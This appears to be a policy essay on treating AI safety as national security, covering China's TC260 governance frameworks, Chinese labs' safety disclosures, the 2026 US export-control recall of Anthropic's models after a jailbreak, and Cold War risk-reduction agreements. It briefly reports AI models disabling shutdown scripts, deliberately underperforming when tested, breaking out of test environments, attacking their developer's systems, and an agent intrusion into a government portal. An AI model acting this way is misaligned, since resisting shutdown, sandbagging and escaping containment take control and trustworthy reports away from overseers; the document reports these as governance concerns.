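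In February 2024 the standards committee TC260 issued security requirements for generative AI that cover both political control and technical risk. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) translates several passages. The committee told companies to be careful with models that can deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves. The first category of forbidden content is whatever violates "core Socialist values", including incitement to overthrow the socialist system. A company must suspend a user who enters illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row or five times in a day, and its model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of test questions that it should not answer. The standard sets no comparable figure for deception or self-copying.

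In China, the same people sometimes work on both AI safety and national security. Wasil and Durgin quote the computer scientist Fang Binxing, who wrote in 2020 that AI systems defending a "right to survive" could fight human beings and bring disaster. Fang is better known as the chief architect of the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites in China.

The Chinese word for loss of control, *shikong* (失控), is also vague. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing. In general use, it can mean that a machine has stopped following its rules or that people can no longer manage the machine. An official who wants AI kept under control could be thinking of a model that resists shutdown or of a chatbot that discusses the 1989 Tiananmen protests.

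Researchers therefore can't measure securitization in China by counting how often officials say *anquan*, the way Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells counted terms in American texts. They have to look at what officials apply the word to and which measures follow.

### Three versions of one framework

TC260 has published its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, during the government's annual cybersecurity week. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two institutions that helped write the latest version, one of them part of the Cyberspace Administration. No version is binding. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the regulator as reluctant to issue more binding law and content to use these yearly updates to guide companies. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed on state television, compared the framework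 to a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies (华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026)).

| | 1.0 (September 2024) | 2.0 (September 2025) | 3.0 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of risks | Flaws in the technology, and dangers in its use | Adds wider effects on society | Keeps all three |
| Loss of control | A future possibility, last on the list | Human control at critical stages, with emergency stops | Reported cases of models resisting shutdown and deceiving testers |
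| Other main changes | | Open models, jobs, grading of risks | Agents, robots, cyberattacks that AI starts by itself |

Geopolitechs compares version 1.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework to a declaration and version 2.0 to an instruction manual. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists risk grading among the main changes in 2025. Officials grade an AI application by its capability, purpose and scale of use. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) note that 2.0 was also the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the dangers of open models, whose weights anyone can download. They find its remedy thin because it amounts to a call for better assessment.

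Thorbecke writes that version 3.0 "explicitly adds loss of control risks", but version 1.0 had already listed the danger that AI might acquire resources, copy itself and attempt "to seize control from humans" two years earlier. In 2025, version 2.0 put human control first in an appendix of principles and proposed "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. Commentators have made a similar mistake about weapons. China Daily highlighted a passage in version 2.0 on terrorists using AI to obtain nuclear, biological and chemical knowledge, but version 1.0 had already listed that danger and told developers to keep sensitive weapons data out of training.

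Version 3.0 takes loss of control more seriously than version 1.0 did. Version 1.0 put it at the end of the risks, under ethics, next to a worry that AI would become self-aware. Version 3.0 moves much of it to the section on technical flaws in models. A box there describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, and broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to raise their scores. The preface adds that AI is showing signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch whether it will exceed humans' ability to predict and control it.

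TC260 attributes these cases to industry reports without naming anyone. The cases closely resemble incidents that American companies and researchers had disclosed, such as Anthropic's account of its models breaking into outside systems during tests. If TC260 drew on those disclosures, American openness helped improve Chinese safety guidance, and more American secrecy would leave Chinese regulators with less to learn from.

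What needs protection has also changed. Version 1.0 promised timely action against risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights, and the matching passage of 3.0 adds risks to human survival and development. The opening principles of 1.0 included safeguarding "national sovereignty, security and development interests", a phrase missing from the opening of 3.0. In Sears's terms, humanity has joined the nation as a referent object. But 3.0 still lists foreign export controls as a risk, and it still calls AI innovation the "first priority", in the same sentence that gives development and security equal weight.

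Chinese officials admit that practice lags behind doctrine. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology center said that China urgently needs regular professional testing to detect polluted training data and back doors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safeguards. Another official said the intended system would combine self-assessment by companies, third-party checks, and spot checks by regulators.

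### What Chinese companies do

Chinese companies have published very little about safety testing. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the firm could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, or 3.6 percent. Only 9 had a result available by the day of release, and the firm found no safety disclosure for 813.

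The count covers only published tests. Companies may have run others without releasing the results, and the results of the required security assessments aren't public. The count also goes back to 2021, when few developers anywhere published such tests. It doesn't include American companies, so it can't show how far behind them the Chinese ones are. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that grades developers, gave failing marks to DeepSeek, but also to xAI in the United States and Mistral in France.

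Practice began to change in late 2026. Tencent (2026) announced its Hy4 model on November 4 and promised a system card, a document describing a model's abilities, tests and risks. Thorbecke reports that the card ran to 81 pages and that Tencent was the first major Chinese AI company to include independent evaluations of frontier risks. Chang (2026) reports in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* that the company had also limited the cybersecurity material in the model's training data. This precaution suits an open-weight model because users who remove its safeguards still can't easily add the missing knowledge.

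Other companies took smaller steps within weeks. DeepSeek hired an outside group to assess whether its V4 Pro could escape human control. Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 before releasing its weights in stages. At the start of December, DeepSeek also published a risk policy that sets stricter conditions for releasing its most advanced models (Ma, 2026, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*). MiniMax offered some abilities of its new M4 only to approved research institutions inside China.

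These steps came twelve years after the doctrine was adopted, so the doctrine can't explain their timing. The models had become more dangerous. MiniMax said it strengthened its defenses because M4 had found ways to attack the company's own systems in tests. Thorbecke also mentions pressure from Chinese officials and from the debate abroad. Commercial motives can also look like caution. Alibaba kept its most powerful model closed, which prevents misuse but also prevents competitors from copying it.

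Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese labs generally treated safety as a legal duty rather than a research priority of their own. Several people at WAIC, the World AI Conference held each summer in Shanghai, said that American chip restrictions make safety worse by leaving labs with less computing power for tests. That is plausible, but these people wanted the restrictions lifted, and a lab with more chips might use them all for training.

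### Is China a counterexample?

China treats AI as a security matter, yet its companies face mandatory assessments, content standards and labeling rules. This is good evidence against the broad claim that a security framing prevents governments from regulating AI. The doctrine can also support precaution against extreme dangers. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025), Weng Chunlu, a researcher at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, warned of an AI accident on the scale of Chernobyl. The paper starts from "bottom-line thinking", Xi's term for preparing for the worst case, and proposes safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup systems.

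The critics mainly object to framing that centers on a rival, whereas the Chinese doctrine centers on protecting the Party's hold on power. Dissidents, financial crises and unacceptable chatbot output can all threaten that hold without any American involvement, so a regulator guarding against them has no reason to drop a rule because the United States has dropped its own. The doctrine also pairs security with development, and competition with the United States enters through development, as it apparently did when Beijing dropped the licensing requirement from its 2023 draft rules. Sheehan and Singer judge that China "currently weighs development opportunities more heavily than risk", in practice as well as in speeches. Where the rivalry does affect Chinese rules, it seems to weaken them, as the critics would expect.

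The political systems also differ. Much of the American argument concerns legislators who cite competition with China to defeat a bill. China's legislature doesn't reject bills that the Party leadership wants, so a rule can survive there despite strong objections based on competition. Ministries and companies argue with regulators, but mostly in private, and outsiders rarely learn who won.

It is also unclear whether the doctrine produced the rules. The Party was censoring the internet in the 1990s, long before Xi announced the doctrine, and would surely have restricted chatbots without it. Sheehan and Singer call control over political content "the core driver" of China's binding AI rules so far. The fairest test of the doctrine's influence would be a binding Chinese rule against loss of control or biological misuse that slowed companies down and did not aid censorship. The planned AI law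 may contain such a rule.

On secrecy, China's example supports the critics. Xi's commission publishes only brief summaries of its meetings, and outsiders can't check the official assessments of AI services. Weng's comparison with Chernobyl also supports them, because Soviet nuclear officials knew before 1986 that the reactor's control rods could briefly increase its power but didn't properly warn the operators. Weng's first of three requirements for safe AI is transparency about algorithms, data and the way people interact with machines. Because the Party also controls the press, it will find that requirement the hardest to meet after an accident.

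### Help and hindrance to cooperation abroad

The best argument that the doctrine helps is that the Party has its own reasons to fear uncontrolled AI. Sheehan and Singer describe its worry that AI might escape "human—and therefore the party's—control", and Thorbecke thinks this obsession with control gives Beijing little reason to let autonomous systems operate unchecked. A foreign government could therefore rely on the Party's wish to stay in charge without having to trust Chinese goodwill. The doctrine also directs officials to attend to common security as well as China's own, and its AI documents repeat the point.

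Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who criticized Amodei's plan in the Global Times, argues that cooperation should start small. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao argues that describing AI development as a race makes cooperation look like a concession, and fears that when governments distrust each other, one could mistake a malfunction for an attack. Xiao suggests exchanges on how to test models, exercises on AI accidents, a way to communicate about incidents, and a dialogue on terminology. Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie has said that recursive self-improvement will require international cooperation to keep the world safe.

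China's doctrine defines national security so broadly that foreign contact is risky for the people who would need to cooperate on AI safety. In 2023 China widened its counterespionage law to cover any documents or data related to national security and interests, without clearly defining either. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Because Chinese engineers can't be sure which facts are secret, it is safest for them not to tell American colleagues about a near-accident.

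Jia Qingguo, a professor of international relations at Peking University, warned in 2022 that a country chasing absolute security would place an unbearable burden on itself and might end up less secure. He was writing about national security in general, but the warning fits AI well.

Sheehan and Singer doubt that the framework was meant as a basis for agreements. They read version 2.0 as a guide for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, partly because TC260 released it at a domestic event a week before the United Nations General Assembly. On this reading, the document is more believable as a statement of what Chinese experts fear, because they were writing mainly for each other. It is also a reason not to interpret a passage on loss of control as an offer to negotiate.

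Another obstacle is that the regulator behind the framework is also China's chief internet censor. A method that makes a model refuse to help produce a nerve agent, even when a user tries hard to trick it, could also make it refuse to discuss Tiananmen. American researchers may reasonably hesitate to share such methods. They would have less reason to withhold a test for whether a model copies itself or resists shutdown, because a censor would have little use for the test.

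The doctrine therefore probably helps cooperation on accidents and loss of control, which the Party fears as others do, and hinders anything that requires foreigners to inspect Chinese laboratories. Even cooperation on accidents would need careful wording. If the two governments agreed to tell each other about serious AI "safety incidents", the Chinese text would use *anquan*, which also means "security", and an official in Beijing could fairly read that as including a fake video of Xi that spread from an American website. The negotiators would have to list the specific incidents they meant.

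## Security institutions as enforcers of AI safety

Defenders of national-security framing argue that safety rules must be enforced, and that in the United States only security institutions can do this. Suppose that days after a company releases a model, someone finds a way to make it write working attacks on power grids. No civilian regulator has a law written for recalling the model, and Congress might take years to pass one. Under export law, officials can take it off the market the same day.

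The argument for having security agencies enforce AI safety rests on expertise and political support as well as speed. To judge how dangerous a model is, an official needs to know what foreign hackers can already do, and much of that knowledge is secret. Few companies have the skill to keep a foreign intelligence service from stealing their model weights. Politicians who would vote against a new regulator will often support the military or the NSA. The alternative to enforcement is to trust the developers. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, says that this leaves national security to the "judgment and goodwill of a few companies".

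### Two plans for government control

Leopold Aschenbrenner took this reasoning furthest. In *The Project*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the US government will take charge of building AGI by 2027 or 2028. He thinks letting a start-up develop superintelligence is as absurd as letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and the AI companies would work for the government much as Lockheed builds aircraft for the Pentagon. Aschenbrenner thinks this would put superintelligence under a proper chain of command and protect the model weights from spies.

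Making security institutions the enforcers of AI safety would not create an independent enforcer, because the officials judging whether a model was safe would answer to the same leaders as the people trying to build it first. The United States tried a similar arrangement with the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress later decided that the two jobs conflicted and gave regulation to a separate civilian body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in 1975.

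*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also relies on security institutions but rejects a Manhattan Project for AI. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who chaired the National Security Commission on AI; and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. The paper argues that no great power could let a rival gain permanent dominance through superintelligence. If one country seemed close, others could spy on the project, sabotage its training runs, hack its data centers or, as a last resort, bomb them. The paper calls the resulting stalemate Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and urges governments to make it more stable, for instance by building data centers far from cities.

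*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that governments keep dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking advanced chips as they track uranium, guarding model weights as they guard weapons designs, and requiring companies to verify their customers' identities. China also has an interest in stopping terrorists, so this part of the plan doesn't require treating China as an enemy.

Sabotage is a crude way to enforce restraint because each side would have to know how close the other was to superintelligence, and a government that misread the signs might attack a data center training an ordinary commercial model. Katzke and Futerman conclude from the danger of attack that neither country should begin a project to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and his coauthors expect the danger itself to deter both countries, which is plausible only if each side's leaders believe the other would attack.

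### How Washington came to control releases

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software flaws, and the White House began drafting an order on testing such models before release. Under one draft, the government would ask companies for access 90 days before release. In May Trump delayed the order, and Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that he said he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China. David Sacks, by then his former AI adviser, had reportedly warned that burdensome rules would slow the race.

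Trump signed a milder version on June 2. Under the executive order, companies may offer the government up to 30 days' access to models that the NSA considers capable enough at cyberattacks. The order says it does not authorize mandatory licensing. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concluded that the administration still had "little appetite to regulate" the industry.

Ten days later the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had released on June 9. Both use the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos, which has fewer, to a small group of organizations for defensive work. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts led it to identify several software flaws and, in one case,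 to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. On the evening of June 12, Anthropic received the Commerce Department's order to block foreign nationals and switched both models off for everyone.

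The department used an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a license requirement on a single company without public notice or comment. Rozenshtein notes that officials had used such letters to stop chip sales to China, but had never enforced export controls on access to an AI model. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not legally required to.

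On June 26 the Commerce Department let approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners it had disclosed to the government. OpenAI said that officials had asked for the limit and that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default". The department lifted the remaining controls on Anthropic's models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. OpenAI scheduled a general launch for July 9, after more testing by CAISI. A White House official told Axios, "No such permission is required or granted".

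Few outside analysts accept that description. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a think tank post, called the scheme an involuntary preapproval regime in practice. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the steps together created a license, though no single one did, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Kessler described much the same pressure when asked how the government could make the next company cooperate, saying that firms now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) also calls the result a de facto licensing system, and asks which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

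These events are the defenders' best evidence. An administration that had revoked Biden's reporting rules and disavowed licensing took control of two companies' releases within a month, something no civilian regulator in the country had done.

### What each step did for safety

| Step in 2026 | Danger it addressed | Known effect |
|---|---|---|
| June 2 order | Cyberattacks using newly released models | Early government access, if companies agree |
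| June 12 export controls | A way around Fable's safeguards against hacking | A new filter, after almost three weeks without the models |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | Mainly misuse for cyberattacks | About two more weeks of testing, with no published findings |

In over 99 percent of cases, the new filter blocks the technique that Amazon found. Anthropic admits that it also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. The danger it removed was probably small, because every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration attack, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Sacks gave a far worse account, in which a jailbreak made a cyberweapon usable and the company refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in its own version, but unlike the government, it has published details that others can check.

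Export controls were also a poor fit for the problem. They restrict what foreigners can receive, so if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak. Meanwhile, the order cut off people who defend networks in allied countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

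The controls may have done more good through the promises that followed. When the controls ended, Anthropic offered government evaluators earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff and computing power for joint work, and quick notice of serious jailbreaks. It also began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The scale would consider how much the jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to find and to use. In June, officials and the company had no such standard and couldn't agree whether they faced a minor flaw or an emergency. But Anthropic had already been working with government testers for nearly two years, so it might have offered some of this anyway.

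None of these steps was aimed at loss of control. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security points out that the order covers only cyber risks, not biological ones, and only models that a company plans to release. Labs also use models internally for research, and Sanders thinks the order could encourage them to do more of that and release less. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that a voluntary review can miss dangers if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find them. OpenAI's agents broke into Australia's Medicare portal in the month Trump signed the order, and the order did not require the company to look for or report such incidents.

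### What civilian regulators can do

Civilian agencies can also act within a day if Congress has given them the power. On January 5, 2024, a panel blew off a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded 171 aircraft of that type. In March 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered five reactors to shut down because engineers had used a faulty computer program to calculate whether the reactors' pipes could survive an earthquake. Officials did not have to describe the danger as foreign in either case.

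Civilian regulators can also be slow or too close to an industry. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, which later crashed twice, killing 346 people. After the second crash, in March 2019, China grounded the plane within about a day, while the FAA took three days.

The need for secret knowledge isn't a decisive obstacle to civilian enforcement either. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps secret the details of the attacks that power plants must withstand, and stages mock assaults to test the guards. In the Fable case, the warning came from a private company, and when members of Congress asked Kessler who had assessed the risk, he pointed to CAISI, part of a civilian standards institute. The Commerce Department is also civilian. The recall shows how quickly officials can act under a security law, but not that a security agency had to be in charge. Daniel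 Remler of the Center for a New American Security wondered why the June order gave the main decision to the NSA when CAISI already had the experience, and thought the choice might put off allies considering American technology.

The defenders have a stronger case when it comes to stolen weights. A civilian regulator can require locks and audits, but it usually can't tell a company which foreign intelligence service has broken into its network. In a memorandum in early June, Trump told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help companies secure their data centers and models. This work is useful and requires people with access to intelligence, but the Congressional Research Service warns that gathering details about models in federal systems would give attackers a new target.

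The European Union has given enforcement of its AI Act to a civilian body, the European Commission. The Commission can demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, test the models, and order a company to restrict or recall one. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. On the Act's original timetable, these powers began in August 2026, two months after Washington recalled Fable. The Commission can also negotiate with companies. PPC Land reports that on June 1 the Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* points out that the Act requires reports of "serious incidents" without properly defining the term for models, as opposed to the systems that companies build with them.

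Germany plans to start its new AI institute from two existing agencies, according to LawAI. The federal cybersecurity agency will handle security, and the Federal Network Agency, a civilian regulator, will handle safety. Germany had not decided how far the institute's mandate would extend beyond cyber risks.

American states have passed laws as well. California requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state's emergency services office, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law gives the state information and some leverage, but no power to stop a dangerous release. Trump has tried to prevent states from going further with a December 2025 order, which the law firm DWT (2025) describes as meant to ensure that the United States "wins the AI race" by overriding or penalizing burdensome state rules. If civilian enforcement is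 weak partly because officials concerned about the race have held it back, that weakness is a poor reason to frame safety as a race.

Courts rarely act fast enough to prevent harm, but they can decide whether an enforcer has the legal power it claims. The June 12 letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela, yet its restrictions covered every foreign national. A critic quoted by Gizmodo said export laws "are not a roving license to ban unsafe products". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a foreigner's prompt counts as exporting a model, since the user never sees its weights or code. The House of Representatives had voted in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests members thought the existing law didn't cover it.

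A legal technology company sued over the order on June 23, and the department lifted the controls a week later. Anthropic complied without going to court, but a company with a truly dangerous model and good lawyers might challenge such an order. A law written for the purpose would give the government a more dependable emergency power.

Framing AI safety as national security also does not guarantee political support. The June order relies on the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to protect civilian networks, but the agency has lost about a third of its staff since 2025, and the president's budget would cut another $707 million.

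### When security agencies want fewer limits

The armed forces and intelligence agencies are customers of the AI companies as well as possible regulators, and sometimes they want a model to do things that its developer considers unsafe. Anthropic's terms barred the government from using its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to use them for "all lawful purposes". In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to loosen the terms, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk. The R Street Institute, a think tank, says the government had never applied that label to an American company. The day after Trump's order, OpenAI signed a contract for classified work.

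Dario Amodei argued at the time that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, which was an ordinary safety objection. He also said that officials had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to remove the limits. Biden had used the same law to make companies report their safety tests, so the powers that defenders want for enforcing safety can also be used against it.

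The Pentagon also had a serious argument. Elected leaders are responsible for military operations, and a private company has no obvious right to veto lawful ones. But few laws specifically address autonomous weapons, so a use can be lawful and still be unsafe. Trump's June memorandum partly addresses this by requiring military and intelligence agencies to make sure the AI they adopt is reliable and controllable. It also bans unlawful surveillance of Americans, which was already illegal, and lets agencies drop suppliers whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with administration policy, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

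The dispute made it harder to tell why the government acted against Fable. Defense Secretary Hegseth celebrated the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic "out of our building—forever". The government reportedly had no plans to treat other models with similar abilities the same way, and Just Security noted speculation that the earlier quarrel was the reason. Two weeks later, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, which suggests that officials were worried about hacking in general, though Anthropic had received an order rather than a request. Whatever the motive, the suspicion is bad for safety because a company that discovers a flaw will hesitate to report it to a government that might use the report to settle another dispute. The Center for American Progress also warns that a president could secretly approve a friendly company's model and hold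 back its competitor's.

The NSA has a conflict of interest because it both defends computer networks and breaks into them. For years it kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret so that it could use the flaw itself. Someone stole the agency's tool for exploiting it and published the tool in April 2017. The NSA had warned Microsoft in time for a fix, but many organizations had not installed it. In May, North Korean hackers used the tool in an attack that disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. The NSA now wants access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Those models will find many more such flaws, and each time the agency will have to decide whether to have the flaw fixed or keep it for later use.

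Security agencies are well suited to stopping thieves and hostile hackers, but someone else has to restrain their own uses of AI. Civilian regulators rarely have the authority to do this. The European Union's AI Act, for example, exempts systems that governments use only for military, defense or national security purposes. In February, a supplier's contract was one of the few restraints available.

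### Whether enforcement depends on fear of China

The June order directs prosecutors to pursue anyone who uses AI to break into computers, and it doesn't mention China. Officials acted because Mythos could find flaws in the software that banks, hospitals and power companies use, and criminals could exploit those flaws as easily as a Chinese intelligence service could. Security arguments were therefore enough to bring about enforcement with little mention of China.

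When China did come up, it weakened the measure. Trump cited the lead over China as his reason for delaying the order, and the version he later signed cut the review period from 90 days to 30. Some in the industry had separately complained that 90 days was too long, so the race may explain only part of the change. Even so, this is better evidence for the critics than Trump's revocation of Biden's order, which he had promised before taking office. In this case, he was ready to approve a safety measure and approved a weaker one after hearing the China argument.

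Relying on export law also directs enforcement toward foreigners, regardless of what officials fear most. To act quickly, officials had to describe a flaw in an American product as a problem of foreign access. A law written for AI safety wouldn't require that. Days before the recall, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed such a law, modeled on the FAA. Independent testers would check the most powerful models for dangers from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a release only on those grounds, and there would be protections against political favoritism. The Center for American Progress would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, but would require public disclosure and let courts review the decision.

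A law that would slow AI development is harder to defend without discussing China. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, added "speed limits" on AI that improves itself to the list of measures Congress should require. Unlike a testing rule, a speed limit could use up much of the American lead, so its supporters would have to say what they expect China to do.

Defenders can reply that Congress won't pass even a testing law unless members fear China. There is little evidence either way. Fear of hacking led the White House to act in 2026, but it has not yet done the same in Congress, where two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, are at an early stage. If either advances, the arguments that win over doubtful members will be better evidence than anything the executive branch did in June.

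## When Cold War rivals reduced risk for security reasons

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, urgent messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. Eight months later the two governments agreed to set up a direct line between their leaders, and over the next ten years they also restricted nuclear tests, missiles and the behavior of their warships. Each still saw the other as a threat to its survival. Rivals can therefore cooperate under a security framing, contrary to the strongest version of the critics' argument. But the agreements were narrow, and both sides kept building weapons.

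### A hotline and a test ban

Both governments had proposed better communications by July 1962, before the crisis, but only as part of much larger disarmament plans, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, a State Department history. In December, American diplomats suggested that the two sides could agree on a hotline separately. The June 1963 memorandum provided for teletype machines, a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a backup radio link through Tangier. It limited no weapons and revealed nothing about either side's forces, so the military had little to object to. Even so, Republicans complained in their 1964 platform that the government had opened a hotline "first with a sworn enemy rather than with a proven friend". During the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, the United States used the line to explain its fleet's movements in the Mediterranean.

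The test ban was much harder. Fear of fallout had grown since 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. Both governments also worried about which countries would get the bomb next. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes Kennedy's concern about China and Soviet fears of a nuclear-armed West Germany.

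A complete ban on nuclear tests failed because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. Instruments could detect explosions in the air from far away, but underground tests looked much like earthquakes, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. They first asked for 20 visits a year, and Kennedy was eventually willing to consider five or six. Khrushchev offered two or three at most. He suspected the inspectors would be spies, and later wrote that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The negotiators resolved the dispute by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, they then needed only 12 days in Moscow to finish it.

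The next day, in his televised *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Kennedy (1963) called the agreement "a victory for mankind". He also argued that it served the national interest because it banned only tests that American instruments could detect, let the country withdraw in an emergency, and was "safer by far for the United States than an unlimited nuclear arms race".

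The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, had argued in April that only energetic testing could keep American weapons superior. Their opposition would have doomed the treaty in the Senate. *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Medalia, 2009) lists the four "safeguards" they demanded in return for their support: an aggressive program of underground tests, modern weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests, and better monitoring of Soviet and Chinese activity. Kennedy gave senators written assurances on all four, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

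Under the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in the atmosphere, which benefited public health. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere for years. The treaty did little to slow the arms race, because the superpowers moved their tests underground. In 1971 the Pentagon official Carl Walske told senators that without the tests conducted since 1963, the Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles might have been only a fraction as effective against defended targets.

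The treaty was also partly directed at China. Kennedy told his negotiator, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Moscow might join in action against China's nuclear program. Khrushchev wasn't interested, but Chinese leaders understood that the treaty would isolate them. The United States and China have no such common rival in AI, though both have reason to fear terrorists who use it.

### Rules for accidents

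By 1969, when the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began, both superpowers feared that a technical fault, a misread radar signal or an officer acting alone might start a nuclear war that neither leader had ordered. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* explains that the SALT delegations set up a working group on this problem, and its work led to the Accidents Measures Agreement of September 1971. Each government promised to maintain its own precautions against accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Each also agreed to tell the other at once about any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and lead to war, and to announce missile launches that went beyond its territory in the other's direction.

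Nixon hardly had to defend the agreement at home, because it took effect on signature and required only precautions that the armed forces had their own reasons to take. Its results are hard to measure, since nobody can count the wars that a notification prevented. Each government also decided for itself which incidents were dangerous enough to report. In November 1979 a training program made American warning computers show a massive Soviet attack, and Brezhnev complained to President Carter about it days later. In 1987 the two governments agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanently staffed offices that exchange these notifications. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, think the centers have proved their worth, but admit that it is hard to measure how much they contribute.

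American and Soviet warships followed each other so closely that they sometimes collided. Both navies understood that an accident between heavily armed ships could start a wider war, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, as the Federation of American Scientists recounts. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972, captains had to avoid collisions, stay out of the other fleet's formations and keep surveillance ships at a safe distance. They could no longer simulate attacks by aiming weapons at passing ships.

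The US–Soviet talks on incidents at sea took only two sessions of nine days each. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this to the naval staffs who negotiated, who stuck to practical matters and avoided political attention. Neither navy had to give up a ship. Officers from both sides then met every year to review complaints, and serious incidents became less common. Eleven other NATO countries signed similar agreements with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*.

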